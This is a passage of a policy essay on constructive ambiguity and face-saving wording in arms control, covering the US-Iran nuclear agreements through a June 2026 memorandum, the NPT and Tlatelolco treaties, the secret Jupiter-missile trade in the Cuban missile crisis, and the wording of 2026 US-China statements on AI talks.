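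Iran had in effect stopped reserving the right and begun using a small part of it. Rouhani could show Iranians that their centrifuges would keep turning. Those centrifuges also made the agreement hard to defend in the United States, where opponents could point to the exact number Iran had kept. Trump withdrew in May 2018. Acton notes that Trump's director of national intelligence had publicly assessed three months earlier that Iran was complying. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent.

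### Moving or postponing the right: 2025 and early 2026

In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for several countries. In principle, both sides could have claimed success, because Iran would take part in enrichment and the United States could say that no purely Iranian program existed.

The idea resembles Article V of the NPT, which offered states the benefits of nuclear explosions without the explosives. Both are weak when a state values the device for its own sake. The negotiators could not agree on where to build the plant. Iran insisted on its own territory, which Washington would have seen as an Iranian plant with foreign shareholders. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American proposal in early June, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites nine days later. The United States joined the attacks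 later that month.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Khamenei was killed. By May, negotiators were discussing a 20-year suspension of enrichment. That length might have suited both governments, because few of the officials who signed would still be in office when it ended. An Iranian leader could call it a pause, while an American leader could say he had stopped enrichment for a generation. The agreement would still have needed wording to address Iran's claim that it could resume enrichment afterward.

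### The June 2026 memorandum

The agreement the presidents signed on June 17 contained no suspension. The copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) has 14 paragraphs, two of which deal with the nuclear program.

In paragraph 8, Iran reaffirms that it will not procure or develop nuclear weapons. The parties agree to settle what happens to Iran's enriched uranium, "with the minimum methodology to be down blending on-site", meaning dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision. They also agree "to discuss the issue of enrichment, and other mutually agreed matters" relating to Iran's "nuclear needs". Until there is a final deal, paragraph 9 commits Iran to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" and the United States to impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region.

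The copies differ in which country they name first. In NPR's text, Iran comes first almost everywhere the two countries appear together, while the United States comes first in the version that an American official read to reporters, transcribed in Axios' *READ* (2026). Governments have long varied the order this way to avoid ranking themselves, and it requires no concession from either side. The operative words are otherwise nearly the same, including in the account of the Iranian news agency's text in China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

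In what appears to be an earlier draft, Astrid's *Memorandum of Understanding between the US and Iran*, Article 8 promised only that a final agreement would address enriched material and other nuclear issues, "including Iran's nuclear needs". The signed text names enrichment and dilution, which the draft did not, so each government got a subject it cared about onto the agenda without getting its position accepted.

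Lincy and Caves consider the phrase "nuclear needs" a direct concession to Iran's claim that it has a right to enrich. The wording gives them some support, because it refers to enrichment and "other" matters relating to Iran's needs, which suggests that enrichment relates to those needs too. But the parties agreed only to discuss enrichment. A need is also weaker than a right, since others can dispute whether it exists, and Lincy and Caves say that Iran has no plausible civilian need to enrich. The phrase seems a reasonable use of constructive ambiguity about whether Iran has the right.

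"Minimum methodology" is more troublesome because it leaves the limit itself unclear, including where the uranium will end up. An American official can say that dilution is the least Iran must do and that shipping the uranium abroad is still possible. An Iranian official can say that the parties have agreed on dilution at home.

Each government described the memorandum to suit its own public. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, quotes a senior American official saying that it would "commit the Iranians to destroying the nuclear dust" and give Washington a "dial" for rewarding good behavior. *Οι Ντόναλντ Τραμπ και Μασούντ Πεζεσκιάν υπέγραψαν εξ αποστάσεως τη συμφωνία*, from News.gr, describes an interview on Iranian state television that presented it as a record of American failure. The presidents signed remotely, and analysts cited in the News.gr article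 thought Iran wanted to avoid a public handshake with officials of a government it blamed for Khamenei's death. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that having both presidents sign made any violation more politically damaging, an audience-cost argument that would also apply to his own president.

### What the "status quo" was

Nobody had written down what the status quo clause was supposed to freeze. Inspectors had not been inside Iran's bombed enrichment sites for a year, so no outside body could supply a baseline either. In *‘Iran just basically put its wish list into this’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), nonproliferation specialist Andrea Stricker says the negotiators should have considered that "the status quo is pretty poor". She would have insisted on restoring the inspectors' access in the memorandum itself.

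*How the MOU's "Nuclear Status Quo" Negates a Good Iran Deal*, from JINSA, a Washington policy group that is very critical of Iran, reviewed Iran's nuclear program site by site and presumed that the three declared enrichment plants were destroyed or inoperable. But inspectors had never visited two deeply buried sites, at Isfahan and at "Pickaxe Mountain", either of which might be meant for enrichment. Iran could honor the clause while still refusing inspectors or doing undeclared work, if the status quo includes those things. JINSA would treat any activity around the declared enrichment sites as a violation, but the MOU contains no such rule.

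Acton raised a similar problem. Iran had been cleaning up and tightening security at its damaged sites. If its engineers dug out buried uranium and called the work environmental protection, Washington would see a violation that Iran could deny.

Iran gave up very little under the clause. Lawfare called it an easy promise to make while much of the material lay "under a literal mountain of rubble". A small concession is not in itself a flaw in a face-saving formula. Kazakhstan also gave up tests that had already stopped, but anyone could see that its test site was closed.

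### Renewed fighting and the stalemate of November 2026

The memorandum gave the parties 60 days to reach a final deal. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later recalled that fighting had resumed only 15 days after the June agreement (ETV Bharat, *یورینیم تنازع پر امریکہ ایران مذاکرات تعطل کا شکار*, 2026).

The nuclear clauses may have had little to do with it. At the end of June, Lincy and Caves described Iranian attacks on ships using a route near Oman to avoid Iranian waters. Paragraph 5 was also vague about conduct. It had obliged Iran to use its "best efforts" to let ships through the Strait of Hormuz and left the strait's future administration to talks with Oman.

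The order of steps made matters worse. Paragraph 13 makes the start of talks on the nuclear paragraphs depend on the start of work on several others, including the end of the American blockade, the oil waivers and the release of frozen funds. CFR's *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach* reports that even before the signing, an Iranian statement had postponed the final negotiations until the other side carried out its commitments. Iran could therefore refuse to discuss enrichment and cite the memorandum as its reason.

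Iran did refuse in November, after reports of a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent, the 2015 limit. Baghaei said on November 15 that Iran was "extremely far" from that stage and had discussed no nuclear details, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). A government that intends to accept a cap has good reason to deny discussing it until the end, so his denial is weak evidence about what the mediators were doing.

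Araghchi sounded more flexible five days later, when he told a state newspaper that he wanted a "dignified" and lasting agreement and that a fair formula on enrichment was possible within a wider settlement. The highly enriched uranium had to stay in Iran, but Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026) notes that officials had earlier called dilution under IAEA supervision a "feasible" solution. Trump said the same day that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept.

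According to an Al Arabiya report relayed by ETV Bharat, the main obstacle was Washington's demand for written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Such a promise would leave Iran no right to hold in reserve. It would also do little about the most urgent problem, that nobody outside Iran knew where the uranium was. In a November 13 report, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores its most highly enriched material. The agency asked for access to the site and for design information on the enrichment plant there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The vehicles could be clearing rubble or moving uranium, an ambiguity Acton had warned about in June.

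Both governments were meanwhile telling their publics that they could do without an agreement. Trump wrote on November 12 that the United States did not need one because "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait". When Vice President JD Vance wrote to propose direct talks, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the letter a sign of the nation's "strength and victory". Statements like these shrink what Putnam called the win-set, the range of agreements that each side would ratify.

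The position hardened later in the month. On November 26, Araghchi said Iran's demands had to be met before the strait reopened and talks continued, while Trump spoke of bombing Pickaxe Mountain if fighting resumed, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. Three days later, Araghchi reported no new progress but said Iran's own two-day plan for reopening the strait was still on offer. He added that the demands were not new and that Trump had already signed several of them, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

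### Did vague wording make the deals fail?

Acton concludes from this history that "vagueness is a recipe for failure." He argues that a precise agreement succeeds even if it permits more than one would like. He contrasts the 2003 and 2004 agreements with the 159-page JCPOA. He warned that the 2026 memorandum could unravel as the earlier ones had unless Washington changed course.

| Agreement | Left open about the right | Left open about the limit | What happened |
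|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Whether Iran was obliged to stop | Whether centrifuge parts and uranium gas counted | Collapsed in under a year |
| 2004 | Whether Iran could ever resume | What "objective guarantees" would require | Collapsed the next year |
| 2013 | Whether Iran had a right to enrich | Very little | Held until the 2015 agreement replaced it |
| 2015 | The same question | Very little | US withdrew in 2018 while Iran was complying |
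| 2026 | Whether enrichment was among Iran's "nuclear needs" | What the "status quo" was, and where the uranium would go | Fighting resumed within weeks |

The pattern fits Acton's argument, but five agreements between much the same parties are weak evidence. Negotiators tend to write precisely when they already agree and vaguely when they don't, so vague wording may only reflect the disagreement that later ends the deal. The agreements also differed in what Iran gained. In 2015 it received large-scale sanctions relief, which the Europeans had not been able to offer in 2003. And judged by how long it lasted, the JCPOA was not especially successful. Its precise terms showed that Iran was complying, but the American president withdrew anyway.

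Defenders of constructive ambiguity would add that the realistic alternative to a vague agreement is often no agreement. The suspensions of 2003 and 2004 had gaps, but they delayed Iran's enrichment program for most of two years. Acton does not really dispute this. He wanted Washington to keep implementing the 2026 memorandum, because returning to war would be worse, and to demand precision in the next round. He also admits that Iran would insist on equally precise benefits in return, and probably on a larger program than Washington wants.

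His argument is much stronger if it applies only to ambiguity about the limit. The 2013 agreement was as ambiguous about the right as anything in the table, and it held. In Antarctica the parties have disagreed about sovereignty for more than 60 years without harming the treaty. Drafters can usefully ask whether the competing readings would require anyone to act differently while the agreement is in force. Kerry's and Rouhani's readings of the 2013 agreement did not, but the two readings of the 2003 suspension did, and the dispute began as soon as Iran went back to making centrifuge parts.

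The 2004 agreement is an intermediate case, because its two readings required the same conduct during the suspension but opposite conduct afterward. This kind of ambiguity delays the dispute, which is useful if something is likely to change before the suspension ends. The Europeans had no good reason to expect Iran to value enrichment less by then.

It also helps to say openly that a question is unresolved. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty lists what the parties disagree about and provides that nothing in the treaty affects their positions. Nobody can later claim to have been misled, and no leader has to hope that the public at home won't see what the other side's newspapers report. The June memorandum took the opposite approach. Acton quotes an unnamed American official as saying that "people shouldn't read too much into the language" because the real understandings lay outside the document.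 An unwritten understanding is about the worst form a limit can take, since outsiders cannot check it and a leader's successor may never learn of it.

### Is a reserved right a way of hedging?

One objection is that a state may keep a right in order to use it later. A government can follow the rules while building up skill and equipment, and be a few weeks from a bomb when it decides to abandon them, which is usually called nuclear hedging. JINSA makes a version of this objection when it says Iran's "self-proclaimed 'right'" to enrich underpins its red lines in negotiations.

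How much a reserved right helps a hedger depends mostly on what else the state keeps, which a rough calculation can show. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). To turn a quantity F of feed into a quantity P of product and a quantity W of waste takes

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, the work needed for one kilogram of 90 percent (weapons-grade) uranium is as follows.

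| Starting material | Work remaining (SWU) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 193 | 100% |
| 3.67% | 69 | 36% |
| 5% | 56 | 29% |
| 20% | 18 | 10% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 2% |

The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much from natural uranium takes some 5,360 separative work units (SWU), the measure of enrichment effort. Under the 2015 limits, Iran could have started with 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium and would have cut the work by roughly 940 SWU, to 4,420. Its 5,060 permitted centrifuges, at about 0.9 SWU each per year, produce some 4,550 SWU a year, so they would have taken a little under 12 months. Starting from 60 percent uranium, the same centrifuges could finish the job with only about 126 SWU,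 in about ten days.

These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the machines and build a weapon, and Iran's known plants no longer work. But Iran claimed the same right to enrich in 2015 as it did in 2025, when the IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The numerical limits therefore account for the difference between a year's warning and a week or two. Dilution is also more useful than its critics allow. Iran could reverse it, as Stricker says, but enriching 5 percent uranium to weapons grade takes about 12 times as much work as starting from 60 percent.

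The objection still has force in two respects. The 2015 limits had end dates, and as those approached, the warning time would have shrunk while the right remained unchanged. A reserved right also gives a later government an easy way to justify ending the restraint, since it can say the country is only resuming what everyone agreed it was entitled to do. That counts against the formula on the fourth test.

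Making a state give up the right would not remove the danger, though. Iran's scientists would know how to build centrifuges whatever their government had signed, and uranium remained in the country after two bombing campaigns. Other governments can reduce the equipment and material, and the uncertainty about where they are. Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment technology but let each other's inspectors in, and few people now worry that either is positioning itself to build a bomb. The UAE has never built an enrichment plant, so it would need years to benefit from leaving its agreement. A reserved right to train AI models, which a later section considers, would raise the same question of how much hardware and know-how a state keeps.

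A drafter who wants a reserved right to save face without providing much of a hedge can therefore word the right generously and record the disagreement openly, as the Antarctic Treaty does. But the clause on the limit should name the permitted equipment and quantities, start from an inspected baseline, and require enough notice before any resumption for the other parties to react. Iran came close to such a bargain in 2015, but neither government has been offering those terms since the war began.

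## Credit for brokering, outside cover and secret terms

American and Iranian negotiators looked for words that each government could defend at home. Outsiders can also make a concession easier to defend. A state that drafts a limit, hosts the talks or mediates them can present itself as the limit's author. A leader can use political cover, meaning an outside ruling, request or endorsement that lets him attribute his concession to someone else. Two leaders can agree to keep one side's concession secret.

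### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Frank Aiken, Ireland's minister for external affairs, began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 against the spread of nuclear weapons. He proposed that the nuclear powers stop supplying the weapons to other countries, and that those countries agree not to develop them. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, by the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll, recounts that Aiken met so much opposition that he withdrew his first draft resolution. He asked instead for a vote on a single paragraph stating that more nuclear powers would make peace and disarmament harder to achieve. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions.

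Most of the resistance to Aiken's proposal came from Ireland's friends. NATO governments were discussing ways to share American nuclear weapons within the alliance, and they feared the proposal would interfere. O'Driscoll's chapter *Ireland* (2023) finds that the United States and NATO were harder to persuade than their adversaries. The General Assembly passed Irish resolutions in 1959 and 1960, and in December 1961 it adopted a third by acclamation, which got around French objections. According to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, the superpowers had never taken the same side on an arms control question at the UN until then.

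Ireland left the detailed bargaining over a treaty to the nuclear powers and a disarmament committee in Geneva. When the NPT opened for signature on July 1, 1968, Ireland signed in London, Washington and Moscow. Aiken went to Moscow although the two countries had no diplomatic relations, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*.

Irish governments have claimed the credit ever since. *Nuclear Disarmament*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, says Ireland was the first country invited to sign the treaty, and the Government of Ireland's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* says Ireland was the first to sign. *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time* (The Irish Times, 2025) calls the treaty arguably the country's most important diplomatic achievement.

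The treaty did not require Ireland to give up a weapons program or anything else it was close to having. Aiken's opponents in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, had argued in 1959 that a small country with no nuclear industry and no wish for nuclear weapons should leave the subject to the great powers and stop annoying its friends. The campaign did lose Ireland some goodwill in Washington. But Ireland received credit for its diplomatic work, so the case does not show that credit can compensate a government for restraint.

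Irish authorship was more useful to the superpowers, because neither Washington nor Moscow had to adopt its rival's draft. But the Irish delegation got agreement partly by not mentioning nuclear sharing within alliances, which left part of the limit unclear. The superpowers had to return to the question when they negotiated the treaty.

### Mexico and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Mexico saw Latin America's nuclear weapons treaty through to the end. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared that Latin America should be free of nuclear weapons. Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican diplomat, led the commission that wrote the treaty, which opened for signature in Mexico City on February 14, 1967. It is named after Tlatelolco, the district where Mexico's foreign ministry then stood, and the agency that oversees the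 treaty is also in Mexico City. García Robles shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

Like Ireland, Mexico had no weapons program to abandon, and it did not generate nuclear power until 1989. Brazil and Argentina had larger nuclear ambitions, and Brazil is the better test of whether credit can hold a state to a limit. It had promoted a nuclear-free zone at the UN in 1962, and its president had signed the 1963 declaration, so it could have claimed nearly as much of the credit as Mexico. After the army seized power in 1964, the new government bargained for looser terms.

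The drafters dealt with the reluctant governments through the clause on entry into force. By default, the treaty would bind a state only after every country in the region had joined and the outside powers had ratified two protocols. Any state could waive these conditions and accept the limit at once, as Mexico did in 1967. Brazil ratified the treaty but did not waive the conditions until 1994, the year Argentina ratified.

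For more than 25 years, Brazil belonged to a treaty that did not bind it. The clause kept the treaty open to Brazil and Argentina, but civilian government and their agreement with each other persuaded them to accept its limits. Helping to write the treaty was not enough to commit Brazil's next government, so this case fails the fourth test. Kazakhstan, which gave up weapons it actually had, is a better example of credit mattering, though it also received other inducements.

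### Rulings as political cover

A leader who does have something to lose may care less about credit than about avoiding blame. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, expect leaders to prefer an international legal ruling to direct negotiation when voluntary concessions would hurt them politically at home, because a concession is easier to justify if a court or arbitrator has ordered it.

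They tested this on attempts to settle territorial disputes in the twentieth century, using statistical models to compare attempts that went to a court or arbitrator with direct negotiations between the two governments. Leaders were more likely to seek a ruling when they were more accountable to domestic opponents and when the territory mattered more to the public. A related article, *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006), tests the political cover explanation against others, including a realist one, and notes that governments resolved dozens of such disputes by legal means during the century.

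The main result is about leaders' choices, so it shows that they expected cover but not whether voters gave it to them. A leader's opponents can still blame him for agreeing to go to court. Both governments also have to consent, which probably excludes the disputes that would be most damaging for either side to lose. Trade disputes offer some evidence on what happens after a ruling. When a World Trade Organization ruling against a government partly endorses its policy, the government seems more likely to comply if its legislature has to act. The endorsement makes no visible difference if the executive can comply alone. That would make sense if cover works mainly on people whose votes the leader still needs.

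States have rarely let a court decide what weapons they may develop, so arms control has no close equivalent to border arbitration. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and kept testing after the judges asked it to stop. In 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court held that the announcement was binding. The court gave French leaders no useful cover, because following an order they had called illegitimate would have looked like defeat, so they presented the change as their own decision.

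### U Thant's appeals

A request can give a leader cover where no court has authority. On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons there. He called this a quarantine because a blockade would legally have been an act of war. Nikita Khrushchev called it piracy and told Kennedy that Soviet captains would not obey it. After that, he could hardly order his ships to stop on Kennedy's demand.

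*Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) describes how U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, helped him out of this position. On October 24, at the urging of almost half the UN's members, Thant asked both leaders to suspend arms shipments and the quarantine for two to three weeks. American officials disliked the appeal because it did not mention the missiles already in Cuba. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called it "very dangerous".

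Late that night, before Khrushchev had answered, Kennedy saw that Thant could also help the Soviets stop their shipments "without looking like they completely crawled down," as he told George Ball, the under secretary of state. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, got Thant out of bed to ask for a second appeal. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Stevenson and Ball, October 25*, Stevenson says he suggested that Thant might make "his own proposal".

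The next morning Stevenson handed Thant a typed page with four points for Khrushchev, which Dorn and Pauk later found in the UN archives. Thant sent the points that afternoon, almost word for word, as his own. Khrushchev replied that he had ordered his ships to stay out of the area, "as you recommend", and that the measure had to be "purely temporary". He was doing what Washington wanted, but he could tell his public that he was helping the United Nations make room for talks. The survey finding that UN mediation made Chinese respondents less insistent on force suggests that this kind of explanation can persuade a public too.

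Stevenson later told a Senate committee that Thant's intervention had led the Soviet ships to change course. This overstated Thant's role, because on the morning of October 24, before he sent his first appeal, Kennedy's advisers were already discussing ships that had turned around. The appeals probably did more to keep the remaining ships away and to give Khrushchev a respectable explanation for a retreat he had begun out of fear of war.

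Thant's mediation also restrained Kennedy. On October 25 he told Macmillan that he did not want to fight a Soviet ship while Thant was apparently arranging for the Soviets to stay away. A leader under pressure from his own military can cite a mediator's efforts as a reason to wait.

This kind of cover depends on the outsider's independence, and Kennedy was relying on Thant's while having him deliver Kennedy's words. If the typed page had leaked that week, Khrushchev would have appeared to be following Washington's instructions. The deception was about who had thought of the request. Both sides knew what it required the ships to do, so the deception was less dangerous than hiding an obligation, but a mediator who is caught doing this may be of no use the next time.

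### The settlement of the missile crisis

The missiles remained in Cuba during the pause at sea. On October 26, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting that he could withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade the island. Thant had proposed the same exchange in the Security Council two days earlier. On October 27, Moscow broadcast a second offer that also required the United States to withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

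Kennedy was inclined to agree. He told his advisers that the Jupiters were "not militarily useful" and that any rational person would consider the exchange "a very fair trade". But Turkey sharply rejected it, and many advisers opposed linking the two sets of missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the public and the NATO allies would have seen an open trade as a concession to blackmail. In the first section's model, the material loss (L) was small and the audience cost (A) was large, the situation in which a face-saving formula should help most.

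Kennedy answered on the evening of October 27 with a formal letter that accepted the first offer and left out Turkey. It promised assurances against an invasion once the UN had arrangements to verify that the weapons had left and would stay out. Meanwhile his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised that the United States would remove the Jupiters too. Dorn and Pauk write that this promise would lapse if Moscow ever mentioned it. Most of the president's advisers in the crisis did not know about the promise.

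In case Khrushchev refused, Kennedy had Secretary of State Dean Rusk prepare a statement proposing a public trade of the Cuban and Turkish missiles. Andrew Cordier, a former UN official then at Columbia University, was to pass it to Thant on Rusk's signal, and Thant would propose the trade himself. Kennedy could then have accepted it from the United Nations, the same favor he had just arranged for Khrushchev. Macmillan's own idea for saving "the Russians' face" was to immobilize Britain's Thor missiles under UN supervision during the talks.

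Neither plan was needed, because Khrushchev accepted the noninvasion deal over Radio Moscow on October 28. According to Dorn and Pauk, he had already told the Presidium that "we must retreat" when Dobrynin's report of the secret promise arrived. The promise reinforced his decision but may not have been what ended the crisis.

### Two accounts of the same meeting

Khrushchev then tried to get the promise in writing. On October 29, Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter that referred to the understanding on Turkey. Kennedy gave it back the next day. He and Dobrynin each wrote an account of the second meeting that day.

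In Dobrynin's cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirms that the president will remove the missiles from Turkey but refuses to put this in even the most confidential letter, saying it might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". He offers only his word as a guarantee and adds that Rusk and one other adviser know of the understanding. In Robert Kennedy's own account, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he instead tells Dobrynin that there could never be a deal on the Turkish bases, and Dobrynin says he understands that there is none.

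Robert Kennedy also wrote up the October 27 meeting for Rusk. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), he rules out any "quid pro quo". A sentence saying that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily if four or five months went by is crossed out by hand.

Dobrynin's version is more believable. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, after Robert's death. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that the diaries it was based on had been "very explicit" that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal, and that he had cut this. The United States also kept to the timetable and began dismantling the Jupiters in Turkey in April 1963. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the Air Force leaders in charge of the work did not know about the agreement.

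### What happened to the public terms

The public half of the settlement was harder to carry out because Fidel Castro, whom Moscow had not consulted, refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba. Thant flew to Havana but could not persuade him. A Soviet-Cuban draft would have admitted inspectors from nonaligned countries if they also inspected the rest of the Caribbean area, including Florida. This would have let Castro present the inspections as reciprocal, but Washington did not agree. Instead, Americans in ships and planes counted the missiles at sea as Soviet crews pulled back the canvas covers.

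The missing inspections left the American pledge in doubt, because Kennedy had made it conditional on UN arrangements that never existed. In a letter of December 11, which the US State Department has published in excerpts, Khrushchev asked him to confirm the pledge at the UN and drop the reservations that American drafters were adding. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had visibly removed its weapons, while American compliance was harder to demonstrate because those commitments were "of a long-term nature". He also hoped they would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied that he needed assurances too, including that Cuba would not attack its neighbors.

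The two governments never signed anything. A later American memorandum, published with the excerpts, describes the understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". It also notes that the missiles had not returned and the United States had not invaded.

### Who kept face

Kennedy lost no face, because Americans believed he had forced the missiles out of Cuba in return for a pledge that required little of him. Khrushchev could say he had saved Cuba, but he could not mention the secret American promise to withdraw missiles too. An open trade would have let him tell the world that each superpower had removed missiles from near the other's territory. His colleagues in the Presidium could learn of the promise, and they had the power to remove him. They did so in October 1964 for many reasons, including the Cuban adventure.

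The secrecy therefore fails part of the third test. Khrushchev could live with the words only by keeping quiet about what he had won, and he had to rely on Washington to honor a promise he could not cite.

When Castro learned that Khrushchev had given up the missiles without consulting him, he refused the inspections that the superpowers had agreed on. The deal had let Kennedy and Khrushchev save face but made Castro lose it, and they needed his cooperation to verify the limit.

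Turkey was spared a public trade but still lost the Jupiter missiles. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* reports the Turkish defense minister's warning that removing them would damage confidence in the United States. Secrecy did not prevent suspicion in Italy, which also hosted Jupiters. Henry Kissinger found that almost everyone in the Italian leadership believed there was an American-Soviet agreement on the missiles.

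### The wrong lesson

In the public version, Khrushchev backed down because Kennedy stood firm. Rusk's remark that "the other guy blinked" became the standard summary. Threats did matter, since Khrushchev feared an invasion and knew that American forces were one step from a war footing. But the public could not know that Kennedy had also made a concession, or that he had been ready to make it publicly through the UN.

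The secrecy probably made later compromises harder. A president who openly traded away weapons in a deal with an adversary would be compared with Kennedy, who appeared to have traded none. The secret lowered Kennedy's audience costs while helping to create a standard of toughness that raised them for his successors. It also distorted the evidence that scholars and officials relied on, because the most closely studied crisis of the Cold War appeared to have been won by threats alone.

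The National Security Archive (2014) reported that 25 years after Sorensen's admission, the Defense Department was still refusing to acknowledge the trade when it declassified records.

### Why secrecy suits a single withdrawal

The promise on Turkey worked because the United States could fulfill it with a single step that was hard to reverse, removing the Jupiter missiles. The removal took about six months, so the promise never had to survive a change of government, and Soviet intelligence could check whether the missiles were still there. A limit on testing or building something is never completed in this way, and a government can break it in any year.

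The withdrawal itself was also public. According to Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy's condition was that nobody mention any connection with Cuba. The Americans hid only the reason for the withdrawal, so Air Force crews could carry it out without knowing about the deal. But people who enforce a continuing limit need to know what it is. Inspectors need a list of what to look for, officials have to write rules, and companies or laboratories need to know what they may not do.

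A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. If n people know it for t years, the chance that it comes out is

1 − 0.995^(n × t)

Nine American officials knew of the bargain at the time, according to Burr and Nuti's article as reprinted by Portside. For nine people over six months, the formula gives about a 2 percent chance of exposure. If 200 people knew, the chance would be 63 percent in the first year, and exposure would be nearly certain within ten. The 0.5 percent is invented, and people with a stake in a secret don't act independently, but any plausible figure makes exposure more likely with 200 people than with nine.

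Secret terms are also hard to enforce. If Kennedy had left the Jupiter missiles in place, Khrushchev could have complained publicly only by revealing the deal, which would have released Kennedy from it. He could have retaliated in some other way, but he could not have rallied other governments against a violation of terms they had never seen. That risk was tolerable for one group of obsolete missiles, but it would be serious for a limit whose parties rely on outside pressure to keep each other in compliance.

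Legislatures make secret terms harder still. Senators who approve a treaty want to know what the country gave for it, and a hidden concession that comes out later gives a new government a good excuse to leave the treaty. In the United States, the Case Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the text of binding international agreements, though secret ones go only to the foreign affairs committees. A later amendment covers oral agreements as well, so refusing to put anything on paper, as Robert Kennedy did in 1962, would no longer be enough to keep such an agreement from Congress.

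Defenders of secrecy can reply that Kennedy might not have been able to make the trade in public, and that a misleading history did little harm compared with a nuclear war. That argument is strong for a thirteen-day emergency. Governments negotiating a long-term limit usually have more time, and they can keep their talks private without keeping the terms secret. Private talks let leaders explore a concession before their opponents at home can attack it, and publishing the final terms gives inspectors and legislators the information they need.

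## The wording of US and Chinese statements on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments also began official talks on artificial intelligence (AI). Nothing either government published about these meetings limits the training of AI models, but the wording shows how each leader was willing to describe restraint in public before agreeing to any.

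Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing the planned talks in May, called the two countries the "AI superpowers" and the United States "the undisputed leader in the world", according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* He said they would discuss how to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. A leader can pursue that aim without weakening a prestige pledge, because it restricts others. Senators did not divide by party over the idea of talks. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it, while Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

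Each side later suggested that the other was acting out of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. In September Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Such claims do no harm while neither side has conceded anything, but they would make a real limit harder to defend, because whichever government moved first would seem to confirm the other's claim that it was acting out of weakness.

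### One dialogue with two names

The White House described the September summit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main passages. The fact sheet said the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and would open a channel for reporting incidents. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term.

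Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel but did not confirm the name. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted by the Indian newspaper Mint, but still used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" |
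| Their subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
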